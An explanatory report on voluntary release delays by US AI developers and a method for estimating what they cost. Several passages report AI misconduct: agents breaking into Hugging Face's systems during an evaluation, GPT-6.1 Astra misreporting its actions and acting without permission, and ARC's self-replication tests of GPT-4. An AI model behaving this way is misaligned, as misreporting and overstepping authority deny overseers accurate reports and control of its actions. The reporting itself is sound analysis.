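# Voluntary release delays by US AI developers and what they cost

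## What holding back a finished model means

A voluntary release delay is an AI developer's decision to withhold a finished model from some or all of its customers for a time. The models discussed here are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without supervision. A few American companies make most of the strongest ones, which the industry calls frontier models. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT series. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes Claude. Google makes Gemini and previously made a conversational model named LaMDA. Each of the three has at some point withheld a model it could have offered to the public, or offered it only to a small group of selected users.

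Developers normally have strong reasons to release a finished model quickly. Training is expensive, a new model brings in little money until customers can use it, and a rival's next release can make it look dated within months. Delays therefore cost developers money, and policymakers would like to know how much. News reports make this harder to work out because they use "delay" and "pause" for several different things.

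### From pretraining to general release

A model starts with pretraining, the first and largest stage. The developer runs text, code and other data through the model for weeks or months, and the model learns to predict what comes next. The result can continue a passage of text but is a poor assistant. In post-training, the developer teaches it to follow instructions, refuse some requests and complete long tasks. Much of this now uses reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned high scores.

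Testing overlaps with post-training. Staff and outside specialists red-team the model, trying to make it do harm so that the developer can fix the faults before release. The developer also measures the model's dangerous skills against its own thresholds. OpenAI sets out its thresholds in its Preparedness Framework. The top level for cybersecurity, Critical, applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without human guidance at each step.

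A company's own staff usually start using a model before customers do, and in 2026 developers began to require checks before this internal use too. For its recent Astra models, OpenAI requires an alignment evaluation (a test of whether the model behaves as its makers intend) before internal use, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a newly trained model for research on future models, as Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported. Limited release follows internal use and gives access only to selected partners or testers. General release comes last, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model.

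A model counts as finished once its training is complete enough that the developer could offer it to customers, even if the developer is still tuning or testing it. The hold is the part of the time between that day and release that the developer chose to add. Outsiders rarely know when a model reached that point. The end of the main training run is easier to date, but counting from then overstates the hold by including weeks of tuning and testing that any competent developer would do. Counting from the planned launch date can understate it, because the plan may already have included extra time for safety work.

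Holding back a finished model can be hard to separate from pausing development, as with GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship of autumn 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) described Astra as an upcoming model and said the company could not rule out the Critical level. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company had delayed parts of both the model's development and its release over several weeks. The release began on 3 September. For some of the delay, OpenAI was holding back a model that was close to ready, and for some it had stopped unfinished work. Neither document gives the date on which Astra would otherwise have been released, so nobody outside the company can tell how much of the delay was due to each.

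### The forms that restraint takes

Full withholding means nobody outside the company gets the model, except perhaps a few testers. OpenAI did this in September 2026 with GPT-6.1 Astra, which researchers had faulted in internal tests. Accounts differ on how final the decision was. Beaumont (2026) described a delay in the Associated Press report *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. Zeff (2026) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* that the company had dropped the release and turned its effort to the safety of later models. If Zeff is right, the hold has no end date, and a successor will take the model's place.

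In a limited release, the developer gives access only to a small group for the time being. Anthropic did this with its Mythos-class models, which only partners working on cyber defence could use until June 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *I take responsibility*, The Next Web).

In a staged release, a developer makes a model available in planned steps. OpenAI made the practice known in 2019 when it published small versions of GPT-2, an early text generator, months before the full one. The steps can also depend on the model's capabilities. When Astra came out, OpenAI planned to give access for advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers first and to other defenders afterwards, while ordinary customers got a version with tighter limits. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) relayed OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might interrupt legitimate work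 unrelated to cybersecurity. Part of a model's commercial value can therefore remain unrealized even after a general release.

When a developer delays a model for tests, everyone waits while it checks something specific. OpenAI delayed its 2025 open-weight model, which anyone would be able to download and run, more than once and for different reasons. In June, its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the research team had done something unexpected and needed more time, as Zeff (2025) reported for TechCrunch in *OpenAI's open model is delayed*. In July, he delayed the release again for more safety tests, saying that a model's weights cannot be recalled once they are out, according to Liberal.gr's *OpenAI*, a Greek relay of TechCrunch's reporting. Only the July delay should count when measuring the effects of caution, because the June delay was meant to improve the product.

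### Delays that look similar

A training pause interrupts the making of a model, whereas a hold applies to a model that already exists. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks in the summer of 2026 and delayed its largest planned run for longer, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The background was a July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. Another pause in September lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Such a pause makes the next model come out later or weaker than it would have.

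Anthropic announced both kinds of restraint on 30 November 2026, and much of the coverage conflated them. It delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That decision involved no finished model, and no particular incident prompted it, as WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* noted. Separately, the company paused the general release of new frontier models until it was better at detecting misuse. Scripps News described the pause as covering new advanced models in general, while Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* wrote of "some" of them, a difference that matters for any estimate of lost sales.

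The timing of these pauses reflects a change in where developers think the danger lies. Altman argued in September 2026 that the industry's older safety rules dealt mainly with deploying finished models and too little with developing them. Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity* summarised his post, in which he also said that OpenAI now writes an explicit safety case before any large RL run it expects to make a model much more capable. In 2022 cautious developers nearly always held back the finished model. By late 2026 they could hold back a model, pause training or limit their own use of the model, and sometimes did all three.

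Other delays have little to do with caution. Meta put off Llama 4 Behemoth, its largest model of 2025, after its engineers struggled to improve it enough. OpenAI made subscribers on its cheaper plan wait some days for GPT-4.5 in early 2025 because it had run short of processors. Governments can also impose or request a delay. In June 2023, Google postponed its Bard chatbot in the European Union after Ireland's data protection regulator objected. By contrast, OpenAI itself decided to delay Astra, though it said in August 2026 that it would work with government agencies to test the model.

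A delay can have both safety and commercial reasons. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra was worse than its predecessor in two respects: it was not always honest about which actions it had taken, and it pressed on with tasks without asking permission. Both are safety faults, but paying customers would also complain about them, so a company with no interest in safety might have held the model back too. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, grants that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost, but adds that at other times circumstances leave it little choice, in ways outsiders cannot easily see. A forced delay should not count as voluntary, even if the company announces it as such.

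### ChatGPT and the list of cases

OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 did much to create a mass market for language models. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) quotes Altman's description of the original as a "bumbling preview". The product had 100 million weekly users a year after launch, and OpenAI put the figure at 1.2 billion in September 2026.

Three of the cases involve models that already existed when ChatGPT was released. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4, a much stronger model than the one ChatGPT used. Anthropic had a working version of Claude, and Google had shown LaMDA to the public a year and a half earlier. Any users Google and Anthropic lost by waiting went mostly to ChatGPT, whereas OpenAI held GPT-4 back while its own weaker product was taking over the market.

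The completion dates for the early cases come from the developers. OpenAI has said GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and Anthropic wrote in 2023 that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022. The earliest firm date for LaMDA is its public demonstration in May 2021. Several of the later dates are less certain because a chief executive or spokesperson gave them in passing.

| Developer | Model | Finished | Released | Length of the hold | Stated reason |
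|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-2 | By February 2019 | In steps; full version in November 2019 | About nine months | Fear of misuse, such as mass-produced deceptive text |
| Google | LaMDA | By May 2021 | March 2023, inside Bard, to people on a waiting list | Up to 22 months | Accuracy and safety of its answers; risk to Google's reputation |
| Anthropic | Claude (first version) | Spring 2022 | March 2023 | Up to about a year | Safety research first; reluctance to speed up the field |
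| OpenAI | GPT-4 | August 2022 | March 2023 | About seven months | Red-teaming and safety improvements |
| OpenAI | Open-weight model (gpt-oss) | About July 2025 | August 2025 | About three weeks | Further safety tests, since nobody can recall released weights |
| Anthropic | Mythos-class models | February 2026 | June 2026; cyber-defence partners earlier | About four months | Safeguards against cyber misuse not yet strong enough |
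| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | No date given; in testing by 7 August 2026 | From 3 September 2026 | Several weeks, partly a training pause | Critical cybersecurity capability |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | By late September 2026 | Planned for October 2026, then withheld | Open-ended | Dishonesty about its actions; exceeding its authority |
| Anthropic | New frontier models, unnamed | No date given | On hold from the announcement of 30 November 2026 | Open-ended | Detection of misuse not yet good enough |

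Most of the delay lengths in the table are upper limits. They are counted from the earliest date the developer is known to have had the model, and they include work the developer would have done anyway. LaMDA is the extreme case, because the version released to the public in 2023 was lighter than the one Google first showed, and the 22 months include a good deal of ordinary development. The Mythos figure is firmer because Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave both months himself, though partners were using the models for part of that time.

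### Why the cost matters

By the end of 2026 Amodei was asking for laws that would require independent testing of frontier models and let regulators block the training or release of models that fell short on safety. A standard objection to such rules is that developers who delay will lose the market to those who don't, whether a less careful American company or a Chinese one beyond the law's reach. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a partisan site, makes a crude version of this objection. It mocks the idea that China would respect a speed limit and repeats a jibe that Google presses ahead while Anthropic appeals to government. The article also quotes a start-up founder, Brivael Le Pogam, who complains instead that rules for frontier companies help incumbents keep out new competitors. Release delays provide some evidence about the competitive objection but almost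 none about Le Pogam's.

The companies that favour regulation largely accept that delays weaken their competitive position. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on ChatGPT's fourth anniversary, OpenAI wrote that its September training pause had come "at a real competitive cost" and asked for shared standards so that more careful developers are not put at a disadvantage. Amodei said in October that the Mythos hold had probably used up a significant part of a lead of several months. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he went further and claimed that Anthropic had given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead "at many points". According to Mowshowitz's summary of the essay, he still thinks the United States has enough of an advantage over China to take reasonable precautions. The disagreement is therefore largely about how much a developer loses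 by delaying for weeks or months when, by Amodei's own reckoning, American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

Neither company gave a figure in its statement, and both had reasons to make the sacrifice sound large. Amodei's October remarks were a response to Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who had questioned Anthropic's conduct over an AI safety bill. Opponents of regulation also benefit from a large figure, though for the opposite purpose. The closest thing to evidence is therefore the record of what happened to developers that waited, and to their rivals in the meantime.

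Voluntary delays are an imperfect guide to what a law would do. A company that holds back alone gives every competitor an opening, whereas a testing requirement would slow its domestic competitors too, so on that count voluntary delays should overstate how much a mandatory one would set a company back. But companies choose when to be cautious, and they may choose times when they have little to lose, which would make the recorded cases look milder than a rule that applied to every model. A law would also leave foreign developers free to carry on, so voluntary delays are a closer guide to how it would affect competition with them.

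## How to estimate what a delay cost

An estimate of what a delay cost has to be based on dates, prices and the behavior of customers and rivals. It takes seven steps, which belong in this order because a mistake in an early step carries through to the final number.

1. Date the hold, and keep a range where the day the model was finished is uncertain. The commonest mistake is to count from the end of training. The sign is an estimate that leaves no time at all for ordinary tuning and testing.

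2. Establish the motive. The usual mistake is to accept the developer's announcement as the full explanation. If reports from the same weeks mention another cause, such as a shortage of processors, caution probably explains only part of the delay.

3. Choose the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened had the developer released the model when it was ready. It is easy to compare the company's position before the hold with its position afterwards and blame the hold for the whole difference. A claim that a company lost ten points of market share while it waited has this fault if nobody has estimated how much it would have lost anyway.

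4. Estimate the lost revenue. Only the extra money counts, above what customers went on paying for older models. People often take the company's run rate (its current monthly revenue multiplied by twelve) and charge the hold with the matching fraction of a year. That treats existing customers as if they had stopped paying, and the result comes out close to the company's total sales for the period.

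5. Look at what rivals did. Check whether a competitor released a comparable model during the hold and whether customers moved to it. Commentators tend to credit the hold with any gains a rival makes at the time, because the dates match. But a large model takes months to train, so a rival that launched a few weeks into the hold had almost certainly planned to launch then anyway.

6. Convert the delay into a lead, the number of months a rival needs to match the developer's best model. A four-month hold takes four months off the lead in released models. It may take nothing off the lead in internal models, because staff can go on using the held model and training the next one. The mistake is to mix the two, and it shows when someone compares one company's laboratory with another company's product. Whether repeated holds add up is a separate matter.

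7. Subtract what the developer gained, such as customers who valued its caution. Writers often credit the developer with benefits that went to the public, for instance fewer cyberattacks. Those belong in a judgment of the decision but not in the company's accounts. If no customer, investor or regulator gave the developer anything in return, there is nothing to subtract.

### A formula for the lost profit

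A simple formula is enough for the fourth step:

cost = margin × extra monthly revenue × (months held + share of customers lost for good × months they stay away)

The margin is the share of each dollar of sales left after the developer pays the cost of serving customers, which is mostly computing. It excludes training costs because the developer pays them regardless of the release date. Extra monthly revenue is what the new model would have added to sales in a typical month.

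The last two terms cover losses that continue after the hold ends, because some customers move to a rival while they wait and don't return when the model comes out. The formula treats these customers as lost "for good" even if they return later, but counts the loss only for the months they stay away. Multiplying the share lost by those months gives the equivalent number of months of full revenue, which the formula adds to the length of the hold.

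As an example with invented figures, suppose a model would bring in an extra $200 million a month at a 50% profit margin, and its developer holds it back for 4 months. Suppose also that 10% of customers leave because of the delay and stay away for 24 months. Losing 10% of the extra revenue for 24 months equals losing all of it for 2.4 months, so the total loss is 6.4 months of extra revenue. At $100 million of profit a month, the delay costs $640 million. If no customers leave, the cost is $400 million.

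| Months held | Customers lost for good | Months away | Lost profit (invented figures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | None | – | $400 million |
| 4 | 5% | 24 | $520 million |
| 4 | 10% | 12 | $520 million |
| 4 | 10% | 24 | $640 million |
| 4 | 20% | 24 | $880 million |

The hold is the same length in every row, but the highest figure is more than twice the lowest. An honest estimate for a real case will therefore usually be a range, with most of its width due to uncertainty about how many customers will return.

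The formula assumes that the next model arrives on its original date, so a delay shortens the held model's time on sale. If the whole schedule slips, the developer collects some of the money later instead of losing it. The formula also assumes that the developer has enough processors to serve the extra demand. A company that is already short of processors loses less by waiting.

A more serious gap is that departing customers stop all their spending, including on older models. If the older models in the example earned another $300 million a month at the same margin, losing a tenth of that for 24 months would cost a further $360 million and bring the total to $1 billion. For a company with a large existing business, the old revenue at risk can matter more than the new revenue postponed by the delay.

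### How readily business customers change models

Much of the evidence on business buyers comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. It measures use in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Switching models there takes little effort, so its data probably overstate how easily a typical company would switch.

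Fradkin (2025), in *Demand for LLMs*, collected daily usage figures for 249 models on the marketplace from 11 January to 11 April 2025 and examined how usage of competing models changed around three launches. Usage of each new model jumped and settled within a few weeks, which suggests that buyers try new models quickly. This was true even of Gemini 2.5 Pro, although Google's earlier models had not led the benchmarks. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, usage of its own Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell, while usage of the DeepSeek, OpenAI and Meta models he compared showed no obvious change. Usage of the rivals he examined did not visibly fall after Google's two Gemini launches, which seemed to bring in new demand.

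If Anthropic had held Claude 3.7 Sonnet for two months, most of its buyers would probably have kept paying for the older Sonnet, so the extra revenue in the formula would have been much smaller than the new model's total sales. If Google had held one of the Gemini models, it would have lost usage that it wasn't getting from any older product. Fradkin is cautious about drawing conclusions from three launches. OpenRouter's daily revenue more than doubled in the period, from about $85,000 to over $200,000, and some of the apparently new demand may have come from people who had just joined the marketplace. His data also leave out the ChatGPT app and the coding tool Cursor.

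He also found that popular apps used several models at once, which should make it easy to shift work elsewhere. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) added data from Microsoft's Azure cloud service and found that firms spread their work across models less than this suggests. More firms used several models over time, but most of them concentrated their use on one. The researchers took this as a sign that firms were experimenting with other models and did not depend on them.

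*When the Model Retires* (2026) comes closest to measuring how often customers leave an AI provider. It studied open-source applications whose provider had shut down the model they used. These applications had to change something, so their choice of a new model is a good test of loyalty. Of 2,236 migrations in which the programmers named the new model, only 8% went to a different provider. Between 68% and 74% stayed with the same provider, and 16% added a second provider alongside the first.

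Unlike a retirement, a hold doesn't force customers to move, which should keep more of them in place. But the developer has no new model to offer them, whereas a provider that retires a model normally names a successor, so a hold could also lead more of them to leave. The 8% makes the 10% in the worked example look plausible for a short hold, but it doesn't show how many customers a long one would drive away. The study also counts applications, not dollars, so a few large buyers could make the share of revenue lost higher or lower.

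The cost of a delay depends largely on whether a rival solves a customer's problem first. *State of AI* (2026), an analysis of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic, found that most users of a model soon drift away but that small groups of early users stay for a long time. These tend to be people who had a task no earlier model could do and who built their software around the first one that could. If the delayed model would have been the first, the developer may lose customers who don't come back. Some users do return after a period of inactivity, however. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) tracked OpenRouter accounts for twelve weeks and found that experienced users stayed longer than others throughout.

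These customers can switch models because of price even when no developer is delaying a release. Closed models, whose parameters the maker keeps private, accounted for about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens between May and September 2025, although they cost an average of $1.86 per million tokens, compared with $0.23 for open ones. By July 2026, the closed models of the four leading American laboratories had only 23% of the traffic, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). The two percentages cover slightly different sets of models, and the laboratories' absolute usage was still growing. Still, a shift that large in about a year is a reason not to assume that customers who stay through a delay will stay for years.

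### Consumer habit

Consumers are more attached to one product, though they readily try others. *Platform Choice, Trust, and Privacy in the Consumer AI Assistant Market* (Zou, 2026) reports a June 2026 survey of 1,999 American adults who use AI assistants, weighted to represent all such users. ChatGPT was the main assistant for 58% and Gemini for 25%. Claude had a much smaller share but was used for a third of coding tasks.

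A smaller survey, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), found that 82.4% of 170 active users had used two or more assistants, and took this as a sign of low switching costs. Its other results fit that interpretation less well. Only 12 of 139 ChatGPT users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 14 of 45 Claude users, which suggests that most people started with ChatGPT. People can also have several assistants and still use one for nearly everything.

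Being first helps, though surveys often measure the advantage loosely. PYMNTS's *The First Chatbot Consumers Try May Be the One They Stick With* found that 83% of 840 users of dedicated AI platforms had tried ChatGPT and 48% had tried Gemini. The survey asked whether people had ever used each product, so it measured each company's reach, not the retention implied by the headline.

ChatGPT's early start did not protect its share indefinitely either. *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits*, from PYMNTS, cites the research firm Sensor Tower, which put ChatGPT at 46.4% of global users at the end of May 2026, after it fell below half for the first time in March. Gemini had 27.7% and Claude 10.3%. Pink, writing for the polling company Morning Consult, reported that Claude's active use rose four percentage points in four months, almost entirely among people with postgraduate degrees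 or incomes above $100,000. These consumers are the most likely to pay for a subscription, so a developer that loses a modest share of users could lose a larger share of consumer revenue.

Two studies help explain why consumers stay. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) examined chat logs and found that people settle early into a way of phrasing requests. When 246 of them moved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, their phrasing became as variable as a beginner's again. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), which studied users who campaigned to keep OpenAI's GPT-4o, concluded that part of a model's value to a person builds up through use and may not carry over to a similar replacement. A new model therefore disrupts some of the developer's users, and a delay postpones that disruption.

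It is less clear whether a consumer launch takes users from competitors. *Three Strategic Bets on AI's Future* used app-store data on seven assistants from May 2023 to December 2025 and found that big launches tended to coincide with growth for the whole category, with little sign that one leading product took users from another. On that evidence, a hold mostly delays when the developer gains its share of new users. The University of Maryland's *New Study Finds AI Assistant Market Isn't Zero-Sum* (2026), a summary of the same research, warned that assistants might start taking users from one another as growth slows.

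The formula needs different inputs for the business and consumer markets. A business usually pays for what it uses, so a better model can raise its bill at once, and the developer loses a lot of extra monthly revenue during a long hold. A consumer pays a flat subscription or nothing, so a new model adds revenue only if it persuades the person to subscribe. Extra monthly revenue is therefore likely to be lower in the consumer market, but the months away may be longer for someone who has become used to another product. None of these studies has data on customers during a hold, so any estimate of the share lost for good is a judgment.

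### How long a place at the top lasts

A developer that delays its best model also loses time when that model would have led the field. In 2026, the research organization Epoch AI measured how long such leads last. It combines more than 50 tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and records each released model that beat every earlier one. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. By June 2026, Epoch had counted 17 changes of leader, and the median leader had stayed on top for about seven weeks.

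| Model | Reached the top | Days at the top |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
| o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 96 |
| o1 | 17 December 2024 | 98 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 61 |
| o3-pro | 10 June 2025 | 58 |

These are the longest leads in the data. Most of the others lasted less than two months, so at the pace of 2024 to 2026, a model held back that long could easily miss its entire time in the lead.

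Losing first place is often less serious than it sounds, however, because companies frequently replace their own leading models. OpenAI's o1-mini and o1 together led for 194 days, and its o3-pro lost the lead to its own GPT-5. A company's lead can therefore last several times as long as a single model's. Epoch AI also counts any higher score as a change of leader, even when the difference is well within the margin of error. It notes that several leads would be longer if it counted only clear improvements.

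The same scores can be used to estimate how a delay changes a developer's lead. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro on 11 December 2025 with a score of 154.7, ahead of Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 153.4. Anthropic passed it 56 days later with Claude Opus 4.6, at 155.6. If OpenAI had held GPT-5.2 Pro for four months, until 11 April 2026, and its rivals had kept to their own dates, its eight-week lead over Anthropic in released models would have become a deficit of about nine weeks. Google would have been ahead too, with Gemini 3.1 Pro at 155.1. Both deficits would have been less than one point, while the range of uncertainty for GPT-5.2 Pro runs from about 152 to 161.

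A lower score doesn't always mean fewer customers. In early 2025 Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost $3 per million input tokens and scored 60.4% on a coding test, while Gemini 2.5 Pro cost $1.25 and scored 72.9%. Fradkin reported that Claude still had more usage on OpenRouter, though Gemini 2.5 Pro was new and developers could at first use only a limited version of it. An estimate should therefore give months behind a rival, points on an index and lost sales separately.

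### The GPT-2 release of 2019

GPT-2 is the simplest case to run through the steps because OpenAI wasn't selling it. The full model had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI described it on 14 February 2019 in *Better language models and their implications*, but released only a version with 124 million parameters. It released larger versions in May (355 million) and August (774 million), and the full model in November.

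OpenAI held back the middle versions for about three and six months and the full model for about nine. In February it said only that it was withholding the model and would discuss the decision again in six months. It switched to a gradual release schedule in May, a change that MIT Technology Review described that August.

OpenAI's motive for the delay is unusually clear. It feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or mass-produce spam, and it had no product to protect or launch to time. It admitted in February that other researchers could reproduce the work, but said it wanted to limit who would do so at first and give the field time to discuss the problem. The natural counterfactual is that OpenAI would have published all four sizes in February.

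Extra monthly revenue in the formula is zero, so the estimated cost to OpenAI is zero however many months the hold lasted. The loss fell on programmers outside the company, who had already built a code-completion tool and several chatbots on the smaller versions and would presumably have done more with the full model. That loss matters in judging the policy.

Rivals' actions are more instructive. OpenAI reported in its six-month review that by August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that the chipmaker Nvidia had trained a model of the same kind with 8.3 billion parameters. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, wrote in *Replicating GPT2–1.5B* that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money on his attempt, and that Google had given him free access to its processors. He intended to release the model on 1 July but dropped the plan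 after talking with other researchers.

In August 2019, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated that training cost about $50,000 at cloud prices and reported results close to the original's on most test collections. They argued that OpenAI's strategy relied on the model being hard to copy, and that their work showed it wasn't, since neither student had worked on language models before. They also thought that defenders needed such a model to detect machine-written text. Willison (2026) quoted an estimate that OpenAI's own training run cost about $43,000 in 2019 and that about $73 of computing could beat the result by January 2026.

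OpenAI's lead was therefore about six months, from its announcement to the students' release of a model this size. For the last three months of the hold, anyone could get a similar model elsewhere. OpenAI acknowledged in November that others had published larger models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field a complete example of a staged release.

In return, OpenAI got research on GPT-2 and time to watch for abuse. Cornell researchers asked people to rate the credibility of the model's writing. The full version scored 6.91 out of 10 and the previous version 6.72, and this small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full version. A center on extremism at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95% of the full model's text, which it considered too low for the detector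 to work on its own.

By November OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Its final report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), concluded that less skilled abusers were a less immediate threat than the company had feared, but conceded that OpenAI could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The report also stopped treating secrecy as a defense, because OpenAI had already described the model and others could rebuild it. Solaiman and colleagues had been largely unable to find out how far the replications had got, and they recommended that AI laboratories tell one another more about unpublished work. They wrote that the value of holding a model back often depends on what other developers decide to publish.

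## Dating the delay in the case of GPT-4

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on the day it began to withhold the full model, so the dates of that hold are public. It revealed GPT-4 only on the day of release, 14 March 2023, and nearly everything outsiders know about the months before comes from what the company and its testers said afterwards. OpenAI says training ended in August 2022, but it has never said when it first had a version it could have sold. Depending on that date, the hold lasted from about five weeks to about seven months.

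### Six months or eight

The August date comes from OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a document on the model's risks and safeguards that accompanied the release. OpenAI wrote that it had been testing and improving GPT-4 since training ended, and had been working on its deployment plan since early August. It released the model on 14 March, a little over seven months later.

In the current system card, OpenAI reports spending six months on "safety research, risk assessment, and iteration" before the launch. The same figure appears in the copy attached to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), a longer paper about the model's performance. Early readers who discussed the passage online quoted it as eight months, so OpenAI appears to have corrected the number. In a footnote apparently missing from the version those readers quoted, OpenAI adds that some safety work began earlier, such as tests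 on copies of the model saved partway through training.

The two figures probably count different things. Eight months is roughly the whole period after training, if August and March both count as full months. Six months matches how OpenAI's staff described the tuning. OpenAI wrote in its launch post that it had spent six months "iteratively aligning" the model. Kahn (2023), in *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'*, reported that Ryan Lowe, who helped lead the team responsible for that work, described about six months of adjustments after pretraining, meant to make GPT-4 both safer and easier to use. In a later post on its approach to safety, OpenAI gave the period as "more than 6 months" and mentioned only safety.

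None of these statements gives the date OpenAI would have released GPT-4 if it had cared only about sales. People who say the company delayed GPT-4 by six or eight months are assuming the delay lasted as long as the work.

### What OpenAI did after August

The largest job was to turn a text predictor into an assistant. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Contractors wrote good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same question. OpenAI trained a second model to predict those rankings and used that model's scores as the reward while it trained GPT-4 further.

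RLHF left GPT-4 inconsistent about what it refused. An early version outlined how to build a bomb but refused to tell a user where to find cheap cigarettes. OpenAI therefore added a second source of reward. A copy of GPT-4 used a written rubric to classify each reply, for example as a refusal in the right style, an evasive refusal or a harmful answer. The training rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

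OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to red-team GPT-4 in August 2022 and eventually used more than 50, in fields from chemistry and nuclear risk to law and education. Murgia (2023) reports in *OpenAI's red team*, a Financial Times article, that each spent between 10 and 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of those she interviewed earned about $100 an hour. Andrew White, a chemical engineer, used GPT-4 to suggest a new nerve agent and, with some added tools, to find a company that could make it. OpenAI then collected more data to train the model to refuse requests about dangerous chemicals. Lauren Kahn, who studied military uses, and other testers found that the answers became much safer over the months.

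If 50 people all worked on those terms, they put in 500 to 2,000 hours in total, at most about one person's working year, and OpenAI paid them $50,000 to $200,000. Outside testing therefore took little money or labor, and most of the calendar time must have gone into retraining the model and testing it again.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to new computers and acquire resources without help, and found that the versions it tried could not. ARC never had the final version and could not train the model further for the task. It called the testing so far insufficient, and another tester, Aviv Ovadya, said that red-teaming alone was not enough, as the Federation of American Scientists reported. OpenAI ran its own adversarial tests on the launch version on 10 March, four days before release, although it had tested similar versions earlier.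 OpenAI was evidently still settling the final model in March.

### The results OpenAI reported

OpenAI summed up the work by reporting that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5, the family of models behind ChatGPT, to answer requests for disallowed content and 40% more likely to give factual answers. Both figures are relative changes on the company's own tests. The 82% figure comes from prompts chosen to provoke unsafe replies, so it does not describe ordinary use. The technical report gives the factuality gain as 19 percentage points. If both factuality figures come from the same test, GPT-3.5 scored roughly 48% and GPT-4 roughly 67%, so about a third of GPT-4's answers still failed on questions designed to provoke errors.

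These figures are a poor measure of what OpenAI achieved in the months after August, because they compare GPT-4 with an older model and some of the gain came from better pretraining. A public test of whether a model repeats popular falsehoods better separates the effect of pretraining from that of tuning. GPT-4 did only slightly better on it than GPT-3.5 before RLHF, but far better afterwards. OpenAI reported about 60% accuracy after RLHF, against 30% for an earlier version.

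GPT-4 did as well on multiple-choice exams before RLHF as after it, and OpenAI said that RLHF tends to lower exam scores unless its researchers work to prevent it. Much of the ability that impressed people in March was therefore already present in August, but the reliability and polite behavior that customers needed came later.

### Whether OpenAI had a GPT-4 to sell in 2022

One argument against calling these months a delay is that the GPT-4 of August was an untuned base model, which OpenAI said its own expert testers had found hard to work with. In the week of the launch, Altman said that such a model does well on tests but is "not very useful" or at least not easy to use, according to The Singju Post's *Transcript of Lex Fridman Podcast with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on GPT-4*. He added that making GPT-4 safer looked very similar to the other engineering that made it useful.

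The version of GPT-4 that OpenAI released could not have existed in 2022 in any case. To reduce factual errors, OpenAI collected ChatGPT answers that users had flagged as wrong and trained GPT-4 on corrected comparisons. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, so most of this work must date from December or later.

However, people were already using an earlier version and liked it. The system card describes GPT-4-early, a version OpenAI had tuned to follow instructions. Nathan Labenz's video company, Waymark, got access to GPT-4 in 2022 through a preview program for customers. By his account, he had joined the project by about October. In late 2023, he told the podcast of the nonprofit 80,000 Hours that the model was "leaps and bounds" better than anything the public had seen. A version that good would have found buyers, even though it refused too much and would have helped people plan attacks.

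OpenAI's safety work mixed jobs that any product needed with jobs that customers would hardly have noticed:

| Work | Would a careless company have done it? | Likely effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Training on human feedback to follow instructions | Yes | Set the earliest possible date |
| Fewer factual errors | Yes, though perhaps less of it | Some delay |
| Refusing harmful requests, and not refusing harmless ones | In part, to avoid scandal | Some delay |
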